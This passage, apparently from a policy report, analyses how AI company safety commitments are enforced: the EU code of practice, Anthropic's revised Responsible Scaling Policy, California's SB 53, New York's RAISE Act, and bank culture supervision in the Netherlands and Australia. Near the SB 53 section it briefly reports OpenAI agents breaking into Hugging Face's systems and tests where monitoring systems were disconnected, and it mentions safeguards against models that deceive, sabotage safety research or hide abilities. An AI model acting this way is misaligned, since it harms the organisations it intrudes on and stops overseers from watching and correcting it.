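Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties or for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a formal request.

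A company that gives the AI Office a false survey result in reply to a formal request risks a large fine, and anyone who worked on the survey could expose the lie. Claims about culture that previously carried no penalty if false therefore become something close to verifiable disclosure, as long as the official asks about a fact. A company asked only whether it has a healthy risk culture would still say yes.

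The Commission is much less likely to fine a company for the culture itself. The code is voluntary and Article 55 does not mention culture, so the Commission would presumably have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and cite its culture as part of the explanation.

The AI Office may also be unable to get the most useful documents through the code alone. Under Measure 10.1, a company keeps track of its "processes, measures, and key decisions" in assessing and reducing risk, so that it can prove it has followed the chapter. A staff survey is arguably such a measure, but the company might hand over only a description of the survey's purpose and schedule and withhold the answers. It also does not have to gather these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them. That saves work, but someone may then assemble the account of a decision long afterward,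 when the outcome is known. The chapter requires companies to keep technical documents about a model for ten years, but it is unclear whether this period covers the records of key decisions.

The chapter also requires a signatory to assess its own framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and to include every instance in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons. This assessment may reveal more about a company's habits than Measure 8.3 does. The March draft had dropped a similar exercise after companies complained about paperwork, and the final version restored it. A company where people hide mistakes will find it hard to write a frank list with dates and explanations. An empty list could mean either that the company followed its framework or that lapses went unreported, but officials can compare it with incident reports and with what employees tell them.

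Samwald and colleagues knew how to write a duty that outsiders can check, because they wrote one for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report must cover seven listed points, and the company must keep the records for at least five years. Officials can see whether a report is late or incomplete, and they can compare reports from different companies. The code does not require a report on risk culture, so officials have no deadline or required content to check.

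Under Measure 8.3, companies mostly describe their culture in terms they choose, and descriptions based on different indicators cannot be compared, so the measure alone does not let outsiders judge a company's culture. It does give the AI Office a reason to ask for a company's survey results or its log of internal complaints. Before the code, a company might have refused such a request on the grounds that these were personnel matters. A signatory has agreed that such records are signs of whether it manages systemic risk properly.

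The AI Office could do quite a lot with that agreement without changing the code. It chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the code's application consistent, and could propose there that every company ask its staff the same few questions, report the response rate, and use the same methods to count concerns and measure response times. But once managers know the questions, some will coach their staff, and Power's warning that people come to focus on whatever leaves a good record applies to surveys as much as to accounts. Officials could limit the damage by comparing the answers with documents written for other purposes, such as exit agreements and the minutes of contested launches.

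Even then the public would see very little. Information that companies send to the AI Office is subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, and the summaries that companies may have to publish cover risk assessments and safety measures. A signatory can publish its survey results, but Measure 8.3 does not require it to. The public has to rely on the AI Office to ask whether a laboratory's staff feel able to object to a launch, and to act on the answer.

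## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the laws that hold companies to their own policies

The EU's code lets companies describe their risk culture in their own terms. Companies also write their own frontier safety frameworks, but a framework commits a company to particular actions, so outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised. But companies can change these promises. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, dropped its best-known commitment, and published a dated list of the changes. Over the same period, California and New York passed laws that penalise a company for breaking its own published policy.

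### How the policy worked in 2023

The first RSP consisted mainly of conditional promises. Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with safeguards against misuse and theft. It arranged these in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratories' safety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to test its models as they improved. If a model developed one of these capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause until they were.

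The 2023 version also set numerical requirements, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic had to repeat its tests at least every three months as it improved a model after training, use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and leave a sixfold buffer so that a warning would come before the danger. An auditor with access to the test logs could have given a yes-or-no answer on whether Anthropic had met the three-month requirement.

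### Eight revisions

Most of the later versions both loosened and tightened the policy.

| Version | Loosened or removed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Three months between tests became six; the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer went | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
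| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Nothing listed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pledge to pause whatever competitors did | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Two thresholds reworded, with mixed effects | A trust outside the board may demand external review and must approve the reviewers |
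| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see fully unredacted reports; the AI research threshold became harder to reach | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction |

Anthropic had plausible reasons for many of the changes. It found that testing every three months forced teams to run evaluations when they could have been improving the methods. Tests fixed in advance might also miss a new danger or signal danger too early, so version 2.0 instead required an argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This may well be better science, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Judging whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold takes expertise and a lot of data, while checking whether a company ran a named test on time takes only the logs.

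In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that required that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, criticizes the timing and says the company did not justify the change. The changelog does give a justification. Anthropic thought the main danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. That is a sensible argument about weapons, but the revision also made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it.

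### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the old policy, Anthropic explains, it had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level "without regard to" what other developers did. But Anthropic argues that society cares about the total risk. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore kept the stricter measures as recommendations and said it could not follow them unilaterally.

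This argument depends on how competitors respond to a pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful company's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless competitor's models carry 3%. If the careful company pauses and its competitor doesn't change course, the total risk falls from about 4% to 3%. But if the competitor takes over its customers and staff, grows faster and its risk rises to 4.5%, the pause has made everyone less safe. Anthropic's reasoning holds only if a pause increases the risk from competitors by more than it reduces the risk from Anthropic. That could happen, but the company offered no estimate in the policy and acknowledged that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen".

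Any developer that considers itself more responsible than the others can make the same argument. If they all do, nobody pauses, and each can cite the others as its reason. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry about frameworks that measure risk against competitors, since one company lowering its standards also lowers the baseline for everyone else. But they also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which observed that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a cautious company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. They suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate. Jacob Coxon gave much the same diagnosis when he left Anthropic.

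The old pledge was also less firm than Anthropic's summary of it suggests. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in version 2.2 under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Readers who had heard only of a promise to pause would not have known about this exception, much as outsiders thought OpenAI had pledged more compute than it had.

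Some promises to hold back remain in version 3.4, all of them tied to competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
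- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic decides whether any of these conditions holds, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know. Since April the policy has also made clear that the company may pause in other circumstances. This leaves Anthropic free to be careful, but outsiders can't tell from the policy when it will pause.

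### Telling a change of mind from a loss of nerve

Anthropic's leaders might revise the Responsible Scaling Policy because months of honest argument had convinced them that a unilateral pause would backfire, or because they saw a costly pause coming and wanted a respectable way to avoid it. In either case they would publish the new version with a thoughtful explanation about collective action, and the explanation could be correct. The people involved may not be sure which motive was theirs, because an argument that favours one's employer tends to seem stronger than it is.

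A published explanation is still useful because outsiders can dispute it, as they can Anthropic's argument about competitors. Stelling and colleagues contrast version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came with extensive public reasoning, with revisions at two other companies. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout parts of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outside testers examine its safeguards. Google DeepMind's third version merged two cyberattack thresholds into one, removed a benchmark of doubling the pace of AI research, and replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified these changes.

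The best evidence of motive would be documents written before the published explanation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body outside the board. This procedure should leave drafts and minutes, and an auditor could check their dates without having to decide what anyone believed. The explanation is more likely to be sincere if staff were arguing against unilateral pauses in 2024, when no model was close to requiring one, and less likely if the first draft appeared two weeks after a worrying test result.

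Outsiders can also compare the wording of successive versions, but they can't always tell whether a change made the policy stricter or more lenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Lowering the damage required made the threshold stricter, while raising the capability required made it more lenient. A biologist might be able to work out which models the new threshold covers, but most readers could not.

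### What outsiders can check now

Version 3.4 calls for more documents than the original policy did. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models and the riskier ones that only its staff use. The report must include test results, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It must also list noteworthy cases in which the company departed from what the previous report described. A separate roadmap sets out public goals for safety work, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Old roadmaps stay online.

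| Promise in version 3.4 | What anyone can check | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| A Risk Report every three to six months | Whether it appeared on time and covers the required topics | Whether the tests happened as described |
| A roadmap of safety goals | Old goals against new ones, except where redacted | Whether Anthropic graded itself fairly |
| Disclosure of every redaction | That something is missing and, usually, a brief reason | Whether the missing text matters |
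| External review in some cases | The reviewer's published findings | Whether a private review took place, and what it found |
| A channel for staff to report breaches of the policy | Very little | The reports, the findings and the quarterly updates to the board |
| No contract terms that stop people raising safety concerns | An exit agreement, if a former employee shows it | All the other agreements |
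| A yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Nothing that the policy promises to publish | The reviewer's report |

The ban on gagging clauses addresses the kind of contract that OpenAI had used. Anthropic may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause cannot stop anyone from raising a safety concern or disclosing that it exists. This promise is among the easier ones to enforce because one former employee with a copy of a contract could expose a breach.

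The reporting channel is well designed for staff. They can report anonymously and choose who receives the report, and if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic has to investigate promptly and document its findings. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. If Anthropic published the number of reports and confirmed breaches each year, outsiders would have some idea of whether staff use the channel, with little risk to anyone's privacy.

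External review is potentially the strongest item in the table. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly unredacted report, and they can publish anything except confidential details, including criticism of the company's conduct. But the policy requires a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or the trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The trust can also demand a review at any time, though that one may be private.

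A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If progress is normally a ninefold improvement a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic changed the baseline for this comparison. Suppose progress once ran at ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, which are keeping it at ninefold. Under April's wording, the pace has doubled, because ninefold progress would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3). Under July's wording, the company must also compare the pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much, so progress would have to reach 81-fold a year (9 × 9) to count as doubled. Anthropic explained that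 the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. This is a fair technical point, and Anthropic made it openly. The same definition also governs compulsory external review and the promises to delay for competitors, so the revision could postpone all of these.

### Scoring a document for its culture

The SaferAI study is the most detailed comparison of frameworks across the industry, and it includes a score for culture. Stelling and colleagues read the frameworks of 12 companies and scored each against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0%, when a framework did not mention a practice, through 50%, for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, to 100%, for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such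 as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

The overall weighted average scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The study covers version 2.2 of the RSP, so Anthropic's score does not reflect the 2026 changes. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

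Three criteria concern culture: whether leaders express a strong commitment to managing risk, whether the framework describes a risk culture or its components, and whether it protects staff who speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture.

| Company | Overall | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
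| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 75% | 10% |

NVIDIA came first on risk culture because its framework describes regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and "risk-aware practices" in daily work. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI scored the same for writing that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. None of this shows whether an engineer at any of these three companies could delay a launch. Meta's 0% is even less informative, since Meta may have drills and training that it did not mention in a document about catastrophic risk.

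Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only the published frameworks, so a company with careful habits but a short document would score badly, while one that made good promises and didn't keep them would score well. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. xAI's average on the three culture criteria was still 58%, the second highest in the study. The researchers also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

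Culture hardly affects the overall ranking. It makes up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, and risk culture is a third of that tenth. A company that went from 0% to 100% on risk culture would gain less than one percentage point overall. It could gain most of that by adding a few paragraphs to its framework, without anyone at the company changing how they work.

The study is much better evidence about what companies have promised. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audit, and all 12 scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. An outsider can confirm gaps like these by reading the documents. A company that already followed such a practice could easily say so, unless it was worried about being held to it.

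### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California gave companies a reason for that worry with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom's expert group had recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and welcomed its use of disclosure instead of prescriptive technical rules.

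The law puts these duties on large companies that develop the most powerful models:

1. Publish a framework that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it.
2. Before releasing a powerful new model, publish a report that summarises the risk assessment and what the company did to fulfil its framework.
3. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and give it confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use.
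4. Do not punish staff who report violations, or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though only the Attorney General can sue for it. Unlike the largest penalties in SB 1047, this fine does not depend on any harm or imminent threat, so SB 53 is a form of pre-harm enforcement. The company chooses its precautions, and the state enforces the ones it has written down. This approach, including the 15 days allowed for incident reports, is close to what Anthropic had proposed in its letters on SB 1047.

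SB 53's whistleblower clause covers some dangers that break no rule, as SB 1047's would have. The internal-use summaries are new, and through them officials can learn about a model that a company's engineers have been running for months and the public has not yet heard of. But the company writes the summary, and SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's annual independent audit. The law requires a check that a company has published something, but it is left to employees, journalists and the Attorney General to notice if what it published is untrue.

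New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These are small sums for these companies. If delaying a launch costs a company $5 million a day in lost revenue, a $1 million fine equals less than five hours of lost revenue. But a state could allege several violations at once, and a court's finding that a company had broken its own safety policy would probably damage the company more than the fine. A company about to sell shares or bid for a government contract would have particular reason to avoid such a finding.

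### Which document binds Anthropic

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it presented the RSP as an example of the practices that the law would make compulsory. But in December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the new document would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53.

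The RSP and the compliance framework overlap a good deal, since Anthropic describes much of the framework as an evolution of what it had done for years, but their coverage differs. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, for which version 3.4 of the RSP has no thresholds. The RSP contains the Risk Reports, the trust's power to demand a review and the promises to delay for competitors.

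There are decent reasons to keep the RSP separate from the SB 53 compliance framework. A company that can be fined for breaking a policy will put less in it, so a voluntary document may be more ambitious and more candid. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the RSP does. But because the two documents are separate, Anthropic would breach SB 53 by missing a Risk Report or ignoring a staff complaint only if the compliance framework made the same promise as the RSP. The law does prohibit materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a lie in a Risk Report could be illegal even though failing to publish the report might not be.

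An outsider who wants to rely on one of Anthropic's commitments should therefore first find out which document it is in.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

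OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI said the framework calls for the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe the model had that ability.

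Both sides have reasonable arguments. Companies often discover what a rule means only when they apply it, as Anthropic did with its first RSP, and OpenAI published its interpretation where critics could find it. But OpenAI published it at the same time as the launch that depended on it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". A model can do long tasks under a person's direction without being autonomous in the relevant sense, but the description makes the autonomy test results important.

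Internal records could settle much of this. If OpenAI's staff had read the rule the same way six months earlier, emails or draft guidance would probably show it. If nobody had mentioned autonomy as a condition until shortly before the launch, the Attorney General would have reason to doubt the company's account. The Midas Project could not demand these records, so it had to argue from the published text.

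The dispute also exposes a weakness in laws of this kind. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly. A safety framework resembles both, because the company writes it and the law can penalize violations. If courts give companies the benefit of the doubt, a vague framework will be legally safer to publish than a precise one.

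OpenAI has since faced official accusations on a larger matter. On 4 August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law. They relied on facts already in the public record, including a press report that earlier tests had turned up cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training had also told reporters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of evaluation data. As with the compute pledge, officials and the public learned such details from insiders who spoke to journalists. No court has to accept the letter's accusations, but attorneys general can follow it with legal demands for the logs.

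### Quiet and open weakening

Anthropic claimed that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. This is mostly right for commitments in the framework that the law covers. A company violates the law if it stops doing what its published framework requires, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This rule would have required xAI and Google DeepMind to explain any material change of the kind they made in 2025. But a company could apparently change a rule, launch a model under the new one, and tell the public several weeks later. The RSP is stricter on this point, since Anthropic promises to publish each revision on or before the day it takes effect.

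The law does not stop a company from openly weakening its commitments. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law did not apply to that pledge as part of the RSP, but it would have made little difference if it had, because it would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and justify it, which the company did voluntarily. A company that reinterprets a commitment, as OpenAI did, may not even have to justify the reinterpretation, because it can say that it has not changed anything.

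When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it warned that without such a law, laboratories might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Version 3.0 of its own policy expanded its disclosures but weakened its commitment about what it would do with a dangerous model. The company gave competition as the reason for the weaker commitment. A duty to disclose does not relieve that pressure, because a competitor can comply with the law by publishing a weak framework and following it.

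Publicity can still have some effect. When a company has to announce that it is lowering a standard, its staff can object, customers can ask questions, and legislators can decide that the voluntary promise should have been a legal requirement. How much this deters the company depends on whether any of these people can impose consequences. They also have to notice the change, and eight revisions in under three years are hard to follow for anyone who doesn't track them professionally.

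A state could make it harder for companies to openly weaken their safety policies, even if it didn't choose the safeguards itself. It could require that a weaker rule apply only to models whose testing starts after the change, so that no company could relax a standard a week before having to meet it. It could also let an outside body judge whether the company's justification for the change is sound. Anthropic goes further in the RSP, recommending that third parties govern all leading developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone that power.

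## Bank supervisors who examine culture

Bank supervisors can go inside a bank and watch how the staff behave. Since 2010 the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has used this access to examine culture directly, with a team of specialists that includes organisational psychologists. California's law on frontier AI lets the state fine a company for breaking its own safety policy, but it doesn't give officials similar access.

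### Why supervisors began

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors mostly checked whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to meet withdrawals. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for other supervisors, concludes from the crisis that the behaviour of directors and managers had often been a bigger problem than the governance structures they worked in. A VoxEU column on the programme adds that bad behaviour causes later shortages of capital and cash, so a supervisor who looks only at the figures may notice the problem too late.

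DNB's main example is the manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate that lenders used to price mortgages and other products. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, paid €774 million in fines and described the employees involved as rotten apples. DNB thought the organization needed examining too, because poor leadership or badly designed incentives might have encouraged the cheating and would remain after those employees left.

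Ordinary enforcement had also disappointed DNB. At one midsize institution with a history of breaches, a fine and changes to the position of the risk department had little effect, so supervisors asked the behaviour specialists to find out why.

### How the Dutch examinations work

An examination starts when supervisors notice something worrying at one institution, or when DNB decides to study a theme, such as decision-making or risk culture, at several. Dutch financial companies usually have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that oversees it, and most examinations concentrate on the first. They follow roughly these steps:

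1. The team reads organisation charts, incentive rules and earlier staff surveys, then settles on a question. At one large institution, supervisors could not tell which of the two boards was really in charge, so the team examined how effective the supervisory board was.
2. It picks one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and collects the minutes and other papers about it. It also meets the management board to explain the examination.
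3. Each director completes a self-assessment. Some have sent a curriculum vitae instead, or a letter saying that they did not understand the questions.
4. The team interviews directors and staff about how they reached the decision, and looks for contradictions between what people say and what they did. When directors on one board kept mentioning "respect", the team asked each of them what it meant, and concluded that good manners were preventing plain criticism.
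5. A survey can ask employees at every level whether, for example, managers act according to the organisation's stated values.
6. Supervisors sit in on a board meeting. They note who speaks, how often and with what effect, and pay more attention to how the directors treat each other than to the agenda.
7. Each interviewer sorts the findings alone before the team combines them, and the team accepts a pattern only if several methods show it. Colleagues who took no part in the examination then challenge the conclusions, as do officials from the other Dutch financial supervisor.
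8. The team rates the behaviour green, orange or red. DNB sends the institution a confidential report, tells the board face to face what it expects to change, and checks later whether it has.

The best feature of this method is probably that it uses a real decision. Directors can prepare good answers about how they make decisions in general, but the minutes of a merger they approved two years ago already exist, and a supervisor can ask why those minutes record no objections.

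By 2015 DNB had carried out more than 50 examinations, including 20 at banks and 17 at insurers. More than half of the boards it assessed had serious cultural problems, and one typical risk was a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged. DNB had picked many of the institutions on the basis of risk, so the same proportion may not apply to all Dutch boards.

*Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews DNB's examinations of 19 banks since 2015. Boards were preparing their decisions better and paying more attention to culture, but about half of the banks still did not involve their risk and compliance departments enough. Roughly half also had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and at those banks DNB found even less critical discussion. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company's confidence in its own culture is a mild warning sign. But the sample is small, and DNB published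 no figures that would let others test the pattern.

One bank in the review had made risk management a priority, but its leaders paid attention only to commercial successes, not to cases where staff had blocked business as too risky. Employees concluded that sales mattered more than managing risk.

### What power stands behind a finding

The Dutch Financial Supervision Act requires banks to organise themselves so that their operations are controlled and sound. DNB treats behaviour and culture as part of this duty, so a bank cannot refuse an examination. DNB also relies on European guidelines, under which the directors who oversee management should be ready and able to challenge it.

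But no Dutch law defines a good culture. For *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) interviewed 25 DNB officials, financial executives and advisers to the industry. One adviser pointed out that DNB could not cite any law that forbids a bank to have a dominant chief executive. It could only argue that this was dangerous and put pressure on the bank.

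DNB usually applies this pressure through persuasion and repeated visits. It becomes more forceful if a board cannot see that its own behaviour is risky, and its supervision has sometimes led to directors being dismissed. Several interviewees hinted at a chief executive whom DNB had persuaded to leave. He later thanked the supervisors, because he had known he was wrong for the job but had not found a graceful way out.

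Many bankers suspected that DNB also had a stronger sanction. Directors must pass a "fit and proper" test before they take up their posts, and some believed that the culture findings influenced it. DNB staff denied any direct connection, though some acknowledged that concerns might leak to other supervisors in routine exchanges. A lawyer who advises boards thought that very little would have changed without this belief, even if it was mistaken. If that is right, the programme works largely because directors fear for their jobs, and that fear also gives them a reason to make their bank's culture look better to inspectors than it is.

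Conley and colleagues concluded that the programme's tangible effect "remains unproven". One director was furious about his board's report, yet two years later the institution had made the changes. At another institution, a follow-up found little change and lasting resentment. The interviewees had all volunteered, and people with worse experiences may have declined. DNB cites a favourable evaluation by an independent consultancy. The evaluation included board members of nine institutions, but DNB's handbook gives only a short summary of the results.

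### Commonwealth Bank and good intentions

Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), conducted its best-known examination of culture much more publicly. In August 2017 it announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest financial institution, after the government's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over breaches of money-laundering law. In earlier scandals, the bank had charged customers for financial advice they never received and sold insurance that used an outdated definition of a heart attack.

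*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) drew on interviews, board papers and minutes, internal audits, case studies and a staff survey. The panel found that financial success had made the bank complacent. The bank tended to deal with operational and compliance risks only after they had caused trouble, and it learned little from its own mistakes or others'.

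Another finding is directly relevant to companies that ask for trust because their people mean well. Staff at Commonwealth Bank trusted each other and placed great value on "good intent". Laker and colleagues considered both part of a sound culture and did not suggest that the intentions were insincere. But colleagues held back criticism for the sake of consensus, managers did not keep checking their trust in each other against good measurements, and people too readily used good intent to excuse poor results.

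The bank's formal records and survey scores could also have falsely reassured an outsider. Its framework for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice", and its customer satisfaction scores led the industry even though managers did not always consider complaints when making decisions. The panel found these weaknesses by comparing different kinds of evidence, which took a team of officials and consultants about six months.

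APRA published the report and raised the bank's minimum capital by A$1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). If shareholders' money costs six percentage points a year more than borrowed money, that requirement would cost about A$60 million a year, which a bank of that size could afford but would want to stop paying. The bank also signed an enforceable undertaking, whose terms Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced. It had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that made named executives responsible for each measure, and an independent reviewer approved by APRA would report on progress every three months.

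The bank accepted all 35 recommendations. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had completed the plan, and published the reviewer's thirteenth report. Outsiders could therefore trace a finding about culture to a list of finished tasks, but could not tell from the list whether staff had become less complacent. The chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank still had to demonstrate that the changes would last.

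APRA then asked 36 large financial institutions to assess themselves against the same findings. In 2019 it raised the capital requirements of the other three major banks by A$500 million each because of weaknesses identified in their self-assessments. The weaknesses may well have justified the increases, but a bank that expects candour to raise its capital requirement will probably be less candid next time.

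From 2021 APRA also surveyed staff at insurers and later at banks, asking the same questions at each firm so that it could compare the answers. Comparison shows a supervisor which firms' answers are unusual, though a firm where staff are afraid to complain may look better than its peers. The EU's code of practice for AI does not require a common survey of this kind.

### Advertised values, staff ratings and a coin toss

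Research on companies gives some reason to prefer staff's answers to management's statements. In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Of these companies, 85% had a section on their culture and about 70% advertised integrity or respect, but the values a company advertised had no significant relation to its performance.

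The three economists then looked at surveys in which employees rated whether managers' actions matched their words and whether management was honest and ethical. Companies with higher ratings tended to be more productive, more profitable and more attractive to job applicants. This suggests that employees know something about their managers that the company's website leaves out. It does not prove that integrity causes profit, since people may think better of their managers when business is good. Profit is also a poor measure of care with risk, as Commonwealth Bank's success shows.

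*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014) tested whether the culture of banking makes people less honest. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. The employees knew in advance which side would win, and each winning toss could earn them about $20. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but honest reports from a whole group should average about 50% wins.

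Employees who first answered questions about everyday matters reported winning 51.6% of their tosses. Those who first answered questions about their work at the bank reported winning 58.2%, which implies that they misreported about one losing toss in six. The researchers concluded that thinking about their profession made these employees more dishonest, and found no such effect among people in other industries.

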